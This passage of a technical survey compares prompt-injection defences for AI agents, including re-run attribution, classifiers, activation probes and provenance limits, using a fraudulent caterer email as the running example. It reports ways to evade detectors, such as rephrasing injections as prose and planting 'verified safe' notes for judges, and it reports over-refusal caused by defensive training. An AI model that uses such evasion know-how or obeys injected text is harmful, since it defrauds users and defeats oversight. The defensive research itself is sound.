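3. It also weakens claims that one thing makes another necessary.

The main experiments used the second level. AttriGuard re-runs the agent with the original request, the agent's own earlier actions and the rewritten tool results, and lets it choose its next calls. Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents the two runs from diverging for unrelated reasons. AttriGuard allows a proposed call if the re-run contains an identical one. If the re-run uses the same tool with different arguments, a judge model decides whether the proposed call still fits the task. If the re-run doesn't use the tool, AttriGuard blocks the call, warns the agent and lets it continue. AttriGuard never calculates CE, because commercial models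 don't provide the necessary probabilities.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on 882 AgentDojo attacks per injection style and compared it with ten other defences that need no training. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard cut the average attack success rate from 16.9% to zero and raised benign utility from 57.6% to 67.4%. With Llama 3.3 70B, it cut attack success from 15.5% to zero but lowered benign utility from 59.8% to 54.4%. CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed only 38.0% of the benign tasks with Gemini and 37.0% with Llama. In a separate test with GPT-4.1-mini, the attack success rate was 12.2% at the first level of rewriting and zero at the second.

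The average run took 32 seconds instead of 11 with Gemini and 41 instead of 14 with Llama. Llama also used about twice as many tokens, not counting those used by the auxiliary model that rewrites text and judges calls.

The researchers then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. With Gemini, it beat MELON in 82% of cases and AttriGuard in 6.6%. MELON is vulnerable because an injection that works only alongside the user's request will not trigger the same call in the masked run. The attacker beat AttriGuard only when the goal was to get the agent to visit a certain website. It did this by replacing the command with a mention that the site had more information.

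### AgentSentry tests each tool result as it arrives

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs its test after a new tool result has entered the agent's context but before the agent acts on it. The software saves its state at that point and can re-run the next decision under four conditions, giving the agent either the user's request or an audit prompt, and either the full tool result or a cleaned version.

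The audit prompt instructs a model to quote any passages in the content intended to control the agent, and to state the action they would cause. The software deletes those passages to make the cleaned version. The prompt is meant to leave ordinary procedures and factual claims, such as an account number, in place.

Let *a* be the agent's pending action and *m* the action that the audit run reports. If *p̂* is the share of re-runs that produce an action with the same tool and arguments, the two main scores are

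*S*ᴸ = *p̂*(*a* | request, full text) − *p̂*(*a* | request, cleaned text)

*S*ᴹ = *p̂*(*m* | audit, full text) − *p̂*(*m* | audit, cleaned text)

A positive *S*ᴸ means that removing the suspicious passages makes the pending action disappear. A positive *S*ᴹ means the same for the action found by the audit. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both are positive. In the reported experiments, it ran each condition only once, so every *p̂* is either 0 or 1.

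Two further rules cover attacks that develop slowly. AgentSentry remembers consequential actions that recent audits found and raises an alarm if the agent later proposes one. It also fits a line to the scores from the last three tool results. If *S*ᵁ is the drop in *p̂*(*a*) when the audit prompt replaces the user's request, and β denotes the slope of a score, the risk is

*R* = ½ (max(−βᵁ, 0) + max(βᴹ, 0))

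The detector raises an alarm if *R* is at least 0.25 and at least one recent *S*ᴹ was positive. The aim is to catch a gradual shift in control from the user to the retrieved text.

The trend rule can also raise an alarm when the pending action doesn't depend on the suspicious text. In one of the paper's examples, a hotel review contained an injected instruction to recommend a certain hotel. The agent was about to look up other reviews, as it would have done anyway, so *S*ᴸ was zero. The trend rule still raised an alarm because the first audit with a positive score came after two steps that counted as zero. The alarm kept the recommendation out of the final answer, but it showed only that the text contained an instruction, not that the instruction had caused the next action.

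After an alarm, AgentSentry keeps the cleaned text and has the agent choose again. Under attack in the workspace tasks, the agent completed 92% of the user's tasks with this repair and 55% when AgentSentry stopped at each alarm instead.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran MELON and AttriGuard in their own setup, which used a larger version of AgentDojo with 949 attacks. Their results for GPT-4o, averaged over three styles of injection, were:

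| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility | Benign tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 0% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 30.3% | 56.7% | 23.7% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |

AgentSentry also stopped every attack with GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Developers usually tune their own system more carefully than its rivals, and both rivals did better in their own papers. For example, Zhu and colleagues measured a 9.3% false alarm rate for MELON with the same model. But the large difference in false alarms is plausible, because AgentSentry deletes only the passages its audit identifies, while AttriGuard rewrites everything.

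In harder tests on 96 longer workflows, where the injection took effect many steps later or came in pieces from several sources, 11 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry, up from zero. AgentSentry also intervened in 9 of 96 harmless workflows. AttriGuard let 71 of the same attacks through, as one would expect of a system that tests every call separately.

On AgentDojo's harmless tasks, AgentSentry raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and the number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0. Under attack, it raised the time from 26 to 50 seconds and the calls from 4.5 to 9.6.

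### When the email is the proper cause

The agent is also supposed to pay the caterer's genuine invoice, and the amount appears only in the email. Here are some more invented probabilities, this time for that payment:

| What the agent has to work from | Pays the genuine invoice |
|---|---|
| The request and the whole email | 0.90 |
| The whole email without the request | 0.60 |
| The request and the email without the invoice | 0.03 |

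The agent may still pay without the request, because an invoice normally calls for payment, but it can't pay without the invoice. Deleting the invoice has an effect of log(0.90/0.03) ≈ 3.4, close to the 3.7 for the attendee list. Both actions depend on the email, but only one is legitimate. A causal test can establish that a passage led to an action, but someone still has to decide whether the user wanted it to.

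MELON doesn't try to make this distinction. If the masked run treats the invoice as an instruction to pay, MELON will block the genuine payment along with the fraudulent one. Its tests included similar tasks, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, and these accounted for all nine of its false alarms with GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues consider these alarms justified because the user has let the agent take instructions from unverified text. Blocking such actions is defensible when the to-do list is on a public website, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the job Jane's colleague has given it.

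AttriGuard tries to let an agent keep using facts for legitimate actions by leaving them in the rewritten text. If a user has asked the agent to pay an invoice, a sentence giving the amount due should still be enough for it to do so. But a statement that the caterer's bank details have changed is also a factual claim, so the rewritten email would still contain the attacker's account number and the agent would probably make the fraudulent payment.

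The AttriGuard tests leave out the clearest cases of this kind, tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine the attacker's intended action. He and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no tool call, and the two exclusions together removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases. They keep tasks with partial delegation, such as writing to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise, where an email to Carol would still count as an attack. The caterer request is close to the full delegation they exclude, as it was with AuthGraph. The attacks that beat AttriGuard in the adaptive test had goals that could pass for a useful step in the user's task, which the researchers compare to the delegation tasks they excluded.

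AgentSentry has the same difficulty with false facts. Its audit looks for text that tries to control the agent, so it may miss a plain statement of new bank details. After an alarm, it checks that sensitive arguments have support, but it counts the remaining text of the email as support. In a test of 19 working attacks designed to evade it, two survived, and both had planted a false recipient as an ordinary fact. The benign tests cover all 97 AgentDojo tasks, including the to-do lists, but the paper doesn't give separate results for tasks that delegate decisions to outside text.

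The outcome for the attendee list depends on how the audit classifies the caterer's line. The audit may well flag the line because it is a request, but the caterer's genuine question about the purchase order number is also a request.

### Why reading the log isn't a causal test

An easier way to find the cause of an action is to have a person or a model read the log afterwards. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads an injected demand for a refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. In the log, the call that issues the refund looks like the obvious cause, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

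Shah's figure of about 14% step-level accuracy for the best model-based judges comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced the Who&When benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

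Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports step-level accuracies of up to 52% on shorter, automatically generated logs and 39% on longer, hand-crafted logs. But these scores measure agreement with three human experts who had also read the logs. Nobody corrected the supposed mistakes and ran the systems again, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a judge had found the causes.

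Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took 47 failed attempts by a coding agent to fix real software bugs, restarted the agent repeatedly from many points in each attempt, and measured how often it succeeded. If a step caused the failure, the chance of success should be lower after it than before it. Four leading models read the same logs and named the first mistake in each. For 66% of the steps they named, the chance of success didn't drop at all, and only 7 of their 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. A model may correctly identify an error that the agent can usually recover from.

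These results are a reason to doubt any detector that infers causes from a transcript, including a judge that reads an agent's reasoning and explains why the agent went wrong. They may apply less to injections, because the failures studied were ordinary ones, and an injection can be easier to spot in a log than a mistaken idea about a bug.

Shah's method re-runs the agent many times from each step and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. Re-running from an early step also redoes every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step from which re-running still makes a statistically clear difference. The method found the right step in small artificial models with a known cause, but Shah hasn't measured its accuracy on real agents, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

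### What an executed counterfactual requires

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose that anyone who blames an agent's action on something in its history should freeze the system at that point, change only the relevant part of the history, and let the agent continue. They also propose measuring how closely a restored copy reproduces the original run when nothing has changed, because otherwise a difference between two runs might come from the copying.

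Their own experiment shows how easily this can happen. They restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Five copies of each state always agreed with one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original. The final results were the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

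MELON, AttriGuard and AgentSentry all re-run the agent with something changed, which gives better evidence of what caused an action than a judge that only reads the transcript. But none of the three papers reports how often an unchanged re-run produces the same call. In work by He and colleagues, results varied between runs even at settings meant to remove randomness. Suppose each legitimate call independently has an 85% chance of reappearing in a re-run, and a detector blocks any call that doesn't reappear. If a harmless task needs six such calls, the detector would block at least one of them about 62% of the time (1 − 0.85⁶). AttriGuard reduces this problem by tolerating different arguments. More re-runs would also help, but each one takes more computation. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts to analyse one failed attempt.

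In a live system, the detector also has to finish before an irreversible action takes place. The software must hold the payment, re-run the decision with stored tool results, and block any action the agent proposes in the re-run. AgentSentry works this way. The method covers only the next decision, because the agent might then try to open a different file or query the bank, which have no stored results. Testing further ahead requires a working copy of the mailbox, the files and the vendor records, plus a simulated bank. Even in Shen and colleagues' controlled setting, only 74% of the runs could be reconstructed exactly.

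Earlier actions can also hide the cause. Suppose the agent has already copied the account number from the attacker's email into the vendor records. If a detector then deletes the email from the agent's history, the agent will still make the same payment, using the company's own records, and the detector will report that the email had no effect. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, changing the history but not the world measures only the direct effect of what the agent sees. To measure the email's full effect, the detector would have to go back to a copy of the system from before the agent read the email.

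## Can the injected text or the model's internal state reveal the attack?

A re-run can test an action only after the agent has proposed it. A defender can check earlier, when the agent reads the email, by examining either the text or the activity it causes inside the model. These checks usually take less computation than a re-run, and they can remove an injection before it affects the plan. But most of them detect signs of an instruction, and the caterer's email also contains legitimate instructions.

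### Scoring what the agent reads

A text classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples labelled as harmless or as injections. It reads a tool result and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags any result that scores above a threshold, often 0.5. The software then either drops the flagged result or stops the task and asks a person (Liu, 2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On*). If it dropped the caterer's email, the agent would lose the genuine invoice along with the attacker's two lines. Other systems send flagged text to a slower model for a second check.

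Liu tested fifteen classifiers on the kind of text that agents read. To get tool results that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's user tasks with no attack present, then planted attacks and repeated the calls. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which, like τ²-bench, simulates customer service, and also used BIPIA, a benchmark that hides attacks in emails, tables and programming answers. The last three columns show how many attacks each classifier caught when Liu set its threshold to flag only 1% of each benchmark's harmless texts.

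| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at 0.5 | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked at 0.5 | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (Meta) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
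| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

In one false alarm, PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's message that it had updated a password. PIGuard's results on AgentDojo and BIPIA differ greatly because its developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA texts. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the results containing the other nine, so training on the instructions as short prompts didn't help it detect them in tool results. Horizon-Labs trained its classifier on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training data that could be checked.

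The best classifiers did well, but they were tested on fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew which classifier was in use could adapt to it. Many of the AgentDojo attacks also address the model openly, for example by telling it to ignore its previous instructions, which makes them easier to detect than the caterer's request for the attendee list.

### The same instruction inside a document

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether classifiers respond to the fact that somebody has planted an instruction or only to its wording. The experiment used two kinds of instruction, one with harmful wording, such as a scam, and one that sounds harmless but changes what the model does, such as telling it to translate its answer. Biswas presented each instruction on its own and then inside a document. An instruction has less authority in a third party's document than in a user's message,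 so a classifier that detects injections should give it a higher score there. The average scores were:

| Classifier | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

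ProtectAI v2's score for the harmless-sounding instructions fell from 0.523 to 0.070 when they were placed inside a document. Biswas concludes that the classifiers react to harmful content and not to the structure of an injection. The table supports the claim about structure, since no score rose by more than 0.004 inside a document. The claim about harmful content fits the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, which scored harmful wording higher than harmless wording both alone and inside a document. It doesn't fit ProtectAI v2, which gave harmless wording more than twice the score of harmful wording when each stood alone.

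The extra length doesn't explain the drop. Biswas surrounded the harmless-sounding instructions with 600 characters of either ordinary prose or meaningless padding. ProtectAI v2 gave them an average score of 0.007 in the prose and 0.600 in the padding. This helps attackers, because a request to a caterer's customer normally arrives in the middle of an ordinary email.

Biswas also set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless direct prompts, and used the same threshold for attacks in documents. ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69% of the harmless-sounding injections, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. The missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, so a system that sent only uncertain cases to a person would let them through. The test texts all came from BIPIA and had a median length of 19 tokens, so they are weaker evidence about long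 emails than about how the classifiers work.

When Biswas gave the missed injections to two small Qwen models, they worked about as often as the ones the classifiers had caught. An automatic rewriter that rephrased 91 injections as ordinary prose raised the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's miss rate from 59% to 99%. But the gentler wording also lowered the injections' success rate against the smaller Qwen model from 38.5% to 15.4%.

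If the classifier is a general language model, an attacker can again write text aimed at the judge. Biswas added a note to each malicious text saying that the content was verified as safe, which raised the miss rate of a Qwen model acting as judge from 71% to 81%. The same note made the ordinary classifiers much better at catching attacks, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's miss rate fell from 56% to 4%. Those classifiers don't follow instructions, and the note was full of words that looked like an attack.

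### Learning the wrong cues

Training the agent's own model to resist injections can produce similar mistakes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 and Mistral models. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama 3 without this training refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. With StruQ training, it refused 6% and 90%. Mistral with SecAlign training refused 1.1% and 89.6%, respectively.

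Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to training data in which attacks tend to appear late in the prompt, so the model learns to treat later text as suspicious. They found two further shortcuts. Adding one word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", to a harmless prompt raised refusals by up to 50%, while comparable technical words had no such effect. Accuracy also fell by up to 40% on subjects missing from the training data.

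These rates show how a defence can score well on attacks without having learned what makes them attacks. A model with the first shortcut might well ignore the caterer's question about the purchase order number if it came at the end of the message. The rates don't predict how often an agent would ignore a genuine email, because they were measured on exam questions rather than tool results.

### SpanGuard asks whether the user authorised the request

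Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPANGUARD*, give the judge the user's request, which ordinary classifiers lack. They argue that a small model struggles to find a suspicious passage in a long tool result and decide at the same time whether the user authorised it, so SpanGuard separates the two tasks.

The first stage divides the whole tool result into blocks. It doesn't try to recognise instructions. It breaks the text at sentences and lines, and also between neighbouring words that have very different meanings in context. It then goes from left to right and measures how surprising each new piece is after the current block *B*:

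*b* = −log P(first token of the next piece | *B*)

If a language model gives that token a probability of 0.2, *b* is about 1.6, rising to about 9.2 for a probability of 0.0001. SpanGuard adds the piece to the block when *b* is below a threshold and otherwise starts a new block. The researchers set the threshold using only harmless tool results, aiming for a false break at about 15% of possible boundaries.

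In the second stage, a small language model receives one block at a time, together with the user's request, the tool call and the field that the text came from. It has to answer two questions:

1. Does the block tell the assistant to do something?
2. If so, does the user's task authorise that instruction, coming from that source?

SpanGuard deletes a block if it contains an unauthorised instruction or if the judge fails to give a valid answer. The agent keeps the rest of the tool result.

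With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, SpanGuard reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.8% to 0.3% for a GPT-4.1-mini agent and from 25.1% to zero for a Llama 3.3 70B agent. Benign utility fell from 73.7% to 70.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 44.2% to 43.2% for Llama. In the same experiments, SpanGuard added 3.9 seconds, MELON added 8.9, and AttriGuard added 19.3.

The size of the blocks made a large difference when Wang, Ma and colleagues gave the same judge different amounts of text:

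| Text the judge receives | Attack success | Utility under attack | Judgments per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole tool result | 0% | 19.6% | 6.8 |
| One sentence | 21.7% | 53.6% | 114.4 |
| One block | 2.1% | 69.1% | 36.8 |

Judging whole results stops every attack but probably also deletes much of what the agent needs. A single sentence may be too little to show what an instruction is for. Splitting the judge's question in two also cut the share of attacks that succeeded to 0.8%, from 18.3% when the judge was asked directly whether a block was an injection.

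An automated attacker that kept rewriting its text in response to the defence succeeded in 12.9% of cases with one search method and in none with another. Against AttriGuard, the same methods succeeded in 9.7% and 19.4% of cases, respectively. These percentages are all consistent with a test of only 31 cases, so the comparison is rough.

SpanGuard's judge applies an unusually careful rule to requests like the user's. A third party's instruction counts as authorised only to the extent that the user delegated that decision. If the third party asks for more data or names a different recipient, the instruction is unauthorised. This gives the judge a reason to reject the request for the attendee list, but the judge must still determine how much the user delegated by saying "take care of these".

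The payment is easier for the attacker because the judge's prompt classifies names, amounts and account numbers as data, and data always passes. A plain statement that the caterer has a new account could therefore get through, as it could with AttriGuard and AgentSentry.

The first stage may also work less well on this email. AgentDojo's injections interrupt the surrounding text, and the researchers measured a sharp rise in surprise where the injections begin. The request for the list follows naturally from other business with the caterer, so SpanGuard might put it in the same block as the genuine question about the purchase order number. Deleting that block would remove both.

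### Activations before and after reading

Other detectors examine the internal state of the agent's model. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has extracted from the text so far. A probe, the kind of simple classifier Ye and colleagues used to study roles, can search these numbers for a pattern. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation, but the defender needs access to the model's internals. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

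TaskTracker was an early detector of this kind. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, recorded the activations at the last token twice, first when the model had only the user's task and again after it had read the external text *x*. The detector uses the difference:

Δ = Act(task and *x*) − Act(task)

A large change in the model's internal state in a particular direction suggests that the model has taken on another task, which the researchers call task drift. They built more than 500,000 examples by pairing user questions with paragraphs and hiding a second task in some of the paragraphs. They trained the probe only on ordinary hidden tasks, such as trivia questions, but included malicious requests and jailbreaks in the test.

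They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. At the best layer, the probes reached at least 0.99 on six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained new probes for each model, so they showed that the method works on different models, but not that a probe trained on one model works on another.

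TaskTracker's AUROC fell to 0.934 on about 13,000 harder private examples, including long documents, several languages and subtler injections. A commercial text classifier reached 0.959. Retraining TaskTracker on similar examples raised its AUROC to 0.989.

TaskTracker can distinguish an instruction from a mere mention of the same topic. Some clean texts contained a question and its answer as part of the prose, while the poisoned ones told the model to answer the same question. Probes on the deeper layers of one model separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.99. But Abdelnabi and colleagues count any instruction that the model follows from external text as drift, even a harmless one. They compare this to the computer security rule that a region of memory may hold data or executable code, but not both. By that standard, the caterer agent malfunctions when it sends the purchase order number,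 even though the user wants it to.

### PVDetector and agents with one purpose

PVDetector replaces the general question of whether an instruction has arrived with the narrower one of whether a request breaks the agent's rules. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, designed it for agents with a fixed purpose, such as one that may answer only questions about recipes. They collect 30 permitted and 30 prohibited requests and record the activations at the last token in every layer. If *h*ₗ(*x*) is the activation vector for request *x* in layer *l*, the average difference between prohibited requests *x*⁺ and permitted ones *x*⁻ gives a direction associated with violations:

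*v*ₗ = mean of *h*ₗ(*x*⁺) − mean of *h*ₗ(*x*⁻)

The score of a new request is the length of its activation vector along that direction:

*s*ₗ(*x*) = *h*ₗ(*x*) · *v*ₗ / |*v*ₗ|

PVDetector combines the scores from the layers that best separate prohibited requests from permitted ones, and raises an alarm when the combined score exceeds a threshold. It needs no attack examples. In tests, attacks lowered the score of a prohibited request but usually left it well above that of a permitted one, even when the model obeyed the prohibited request.

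The tests ran the recipe agent on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, using prohibited questions from two public datasets and five kinds of attack. PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of any group of attacks, and its false alarm rate ranged from 0.3% to 2.7%. The trained text classifiers had no false alarms but missed up to 99% of one kind of attack.

PVDetector didn't outperform the other detectors in every test. On a trip-planning agent running on Llama 3.1, it missed 2.3% of one group of attacks and had a false alarm rate of 2.0%. AttentionTracker, which looks for attention shifting away from the original instructions, missed at most 1% and had a false alarm rate of 1.6%. But with Qwen2.5 7B on the same agent, AttentionTracker missed up to 48.7%. On a simulated factory agent that could read data but not change it, PVDetector caught every attack but raised false alarms on 3.7% of permitted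 requests, more than any of the four detectors it was compared with.

The violation directions also transferred between agents better on some models than on others. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues used the recipe agent's directions on the trip planner, or the reverse, PVDetector missed about a quarter of one kind of attack on Llama 3.1 (24.7% and 26.7%). On Qwen2.5 7B it never missed more than 6%. Each model needs its own directions because the same position in two models' activations doesn't mean the same thing.

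The main test favours the detector in that it includes only prohibited questions the agent had refused before the researchers added an attack. The results therefore show that an attack seldom hides a violation the model had already recognised, but they are weaker evidence about violations it wouldn't have recognised even without an attack.

The attacks in these tests also came from the user, and PVDetector compares the user's request with the developer's rules. The caterer's email is instead an indirect injection. Paying suppliers is part of the agent's job, so the fraudulent payment is not off-topic the way a question about recycling is for a recipe agent.

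### Tests with harmless instructions

More recent work has tested what internal detectors do when a tool result contains an instruction that isn't an attack. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker and receives the advice to use the active voice. Many detectors would flag this advice because it is an instruction. AlignSentinel instead sorts tool results into those with instructions that contradict the user's task, those with instructions that support it, and those with no instructions. It measures how strongly the tokens in the tool result attend to the tokens of the user's request, because this attention tends to be weaker when an instruction contradicts the request.

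Jia, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a benchmark with all three types in eight areas, such as coding and shopping, and found that AlignSentinel detected the contradictory instructions much better than earlier methods did. This is closer to the distinction the caterer agent needs. But an instruction counts as misaligned if it tries to override the intended task, and the request for the attendee list only adds an item to a task that already consists of the caterer's requests.

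Kale and Vishwanath examined probes on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, using about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked runs, so they differ from the attacks in timing and length as well as content. A simple formula that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. The probes reached 0.97 to 1.00, so their scores in this test are weak evidence that they detect the attack itself.

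The researchers then compared each attack with harmless text at the same point in the same task. They also trained new probes on data that included some of these harmless cases. The table shows the median share of cases the probes flagged, both in the applications used for training and in new ones.

| Text at the same point in the task | Usual training, familiar application | Added harmless cases, familiar application | Usual training, new application | Added harmless cases, new application |
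|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacker's request in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Training the probes on better examples removed most of the false alarms, but in new applications the probes also missed more of the plain requests, the attacks most like the caterer's. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool results from the training applications, the new probes still caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications.

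Even the improved probes flagged a third of the harmless instructions in familiar applications. No agent had any reason to carry out these instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, so the test doesn't show how the probes would treat a third-party instruction that the agent should follow.

### Taking up an instruction

None of these signals establishes that the agent has adopted the attacker's sub-goal. Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar scores whether or not the model carried out the hidden task, and Kale and Vishwanath trained their probes to detect whether the agent had read an injection, not whether it had obeyed. Their probes' results have some connection with obedience, because most of the attacks that the improved probes missed in new applications were ones the agent ignored. Establishing that an instruction caused an action would still require a re-run.

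Suppose a better probe could show with certainty that the agent had taken up a new instruction from the caterer's email. It would also flag the genuine question about the purchase order number, because answering that question also adds a step to the agent's plan. The two requests differ in whether the user would approve of them. A probe can detect that difference only if the model has inferred it from the information it has.

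PVDetector suggests this may be possible when the rule is in the prompt. If the operator had told the agent never to send attendees' details outside the company, the request for the list might produce a recognisable sign of conflict, while the purchase order question might not. Wang, Xiao and colleagues haven't tested this on an agent that reads email. The method also couldn't work for rules that are never shown to the model, like the one in Wu and Gong's onboarding folder.

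## Why is an injected sub-goal hard to tell from legitimate replanning?

An attacker can hide a sub-goal in an email more easily when the user has left more of the plan to that email. *Trident* distinguishes three degrees of dependence on outside content.

When a request has no dependence on content, as in the message telling Jane that the user will be late, a detector can treat any extra step as suspicious. A request with partial dependence fixes some details, such as the sender, the subject or the account to pay from, and leaves others to the content. *Trident* gives the example of a request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about the buffet for a weekend get-together. Ordering food would fit that request, changing a colleague's password wouldn't, and paying a deposit to an unknown supplier might. With full dependence, the user asks the agent to do whatever Jane's email says.

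According to *Trident*, a good defence should complete most partially dependent tasks while seldom asking the user for approval. For fully dependent tasks, it must at least prevent attacks, because no policy can always tell the user's intent from the attacker's. The caterer task is only partially dependent, but the instruction "take care of these" is so vague that the same difficulty arises.

### Two worlds with the same email

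A caterer who has changed banks might email to say so. A thief who has taken over the caterer's mailbox could send the same email, word for word, from the same address. If the user's request is also the same, the two cases differ only in the sender's intent, which the detector can't observe.

If a legitimate replan and an injected sub-goal give a detector identical inputs, it raises an alarm with the same probability *p* in both cases (0 or 1 if the detector is deterministic). It therefore raises a false alarm on the legitimate replan with probability *p* and misses the attack with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates always add up to 1, so making the detector stricter reduces misses only by increasing false alarms by the same amount.

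This applies to every detector described so far. A judge reads the same request and email in both worlds. A re-run removes the same line and produces the same change in behaviour, and a probe examines the same activations. A more capable model might reason better about the email, but it would reach the same conclusion in both worlds.

The argument holds only when the worlds match in everything the detector can see. In many attacks they don't, because the attacker writes from the wrong address or asks for something the caterer would never want. The company could also get more information by phoning the caterer on a number it already has, and the caterer would confirm the change in one world and deny it in the other. Knowing how common fraud is also helps a little. If most emails announcing new bank details were fraudulent, a detector that stopped all of them would usually be right, but it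 would also stop every honest caterer with a new bank.

### Who wrote the text, and who may decide

Knowing who wrote the email would settle the bank example, but not the attendee list. Even if the caterer really did ask for the list, perhaps to advertise to the guests, the user may never have meant to let the caterer decide who receives information about colleagues' access needs. Phoning the caterer wouldn't establish what the user intended, so somebody has to ask the user.

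Discussions of prompt injection often conflate who wrote a text with whether the user has delegated the decision to that writer. A provenance label records where a piece of data came from, but not whether the user delegated the decision to its source. The invoice, the question about the purchase order number and the request for the attendee list all arrive in the same email and carry the same label. A monitor relying only on this label must either block every action influenced by the email, which prevents the agent from doing its job, or allow them all, including sending the attendee list.

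Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, base their definition of indirect prompt injection on the second question. They count a text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. Siu and colleagues' earlier definition covered commands from unauthorised sources, and the new definition adds false statements about facts, rules or consequences.

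In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has said that the platform's order record determines the refund. The refund authorised in the record is $899.99, but the amount in the buyer's evidence is $1,074.99. The buyer's claim is an injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a lie about the damage would not be an injection, since the buyer is the proper source for that answer. Zhang and colleagues call such a lie misinformation, and detecting it normally requires independent evidence.

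To test agents on this definition, the researchers wrote requests that state which source decides. Two annotators then independently judged 111 draft cases. They agreed 84.7% of the time on whether the request settled the decision and the attack contradicted it. They agreed more often on whether the attacker could have written the text (92.8%) and whether following it would cause the specified harm (98.2%). People would probably disagree more often about ordinary requests, which seldom name the source that decides.

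### The provenance theorem

Even the question of who wrote a text can be hard to answer from inside a language model. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a paper from June, derive a limit on how well anyone could do it. Let *Z* be the model's internal representation of a piece of text. The task is to infer from *Z* alone whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

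*P*ₑ = (1 − TV) / 2

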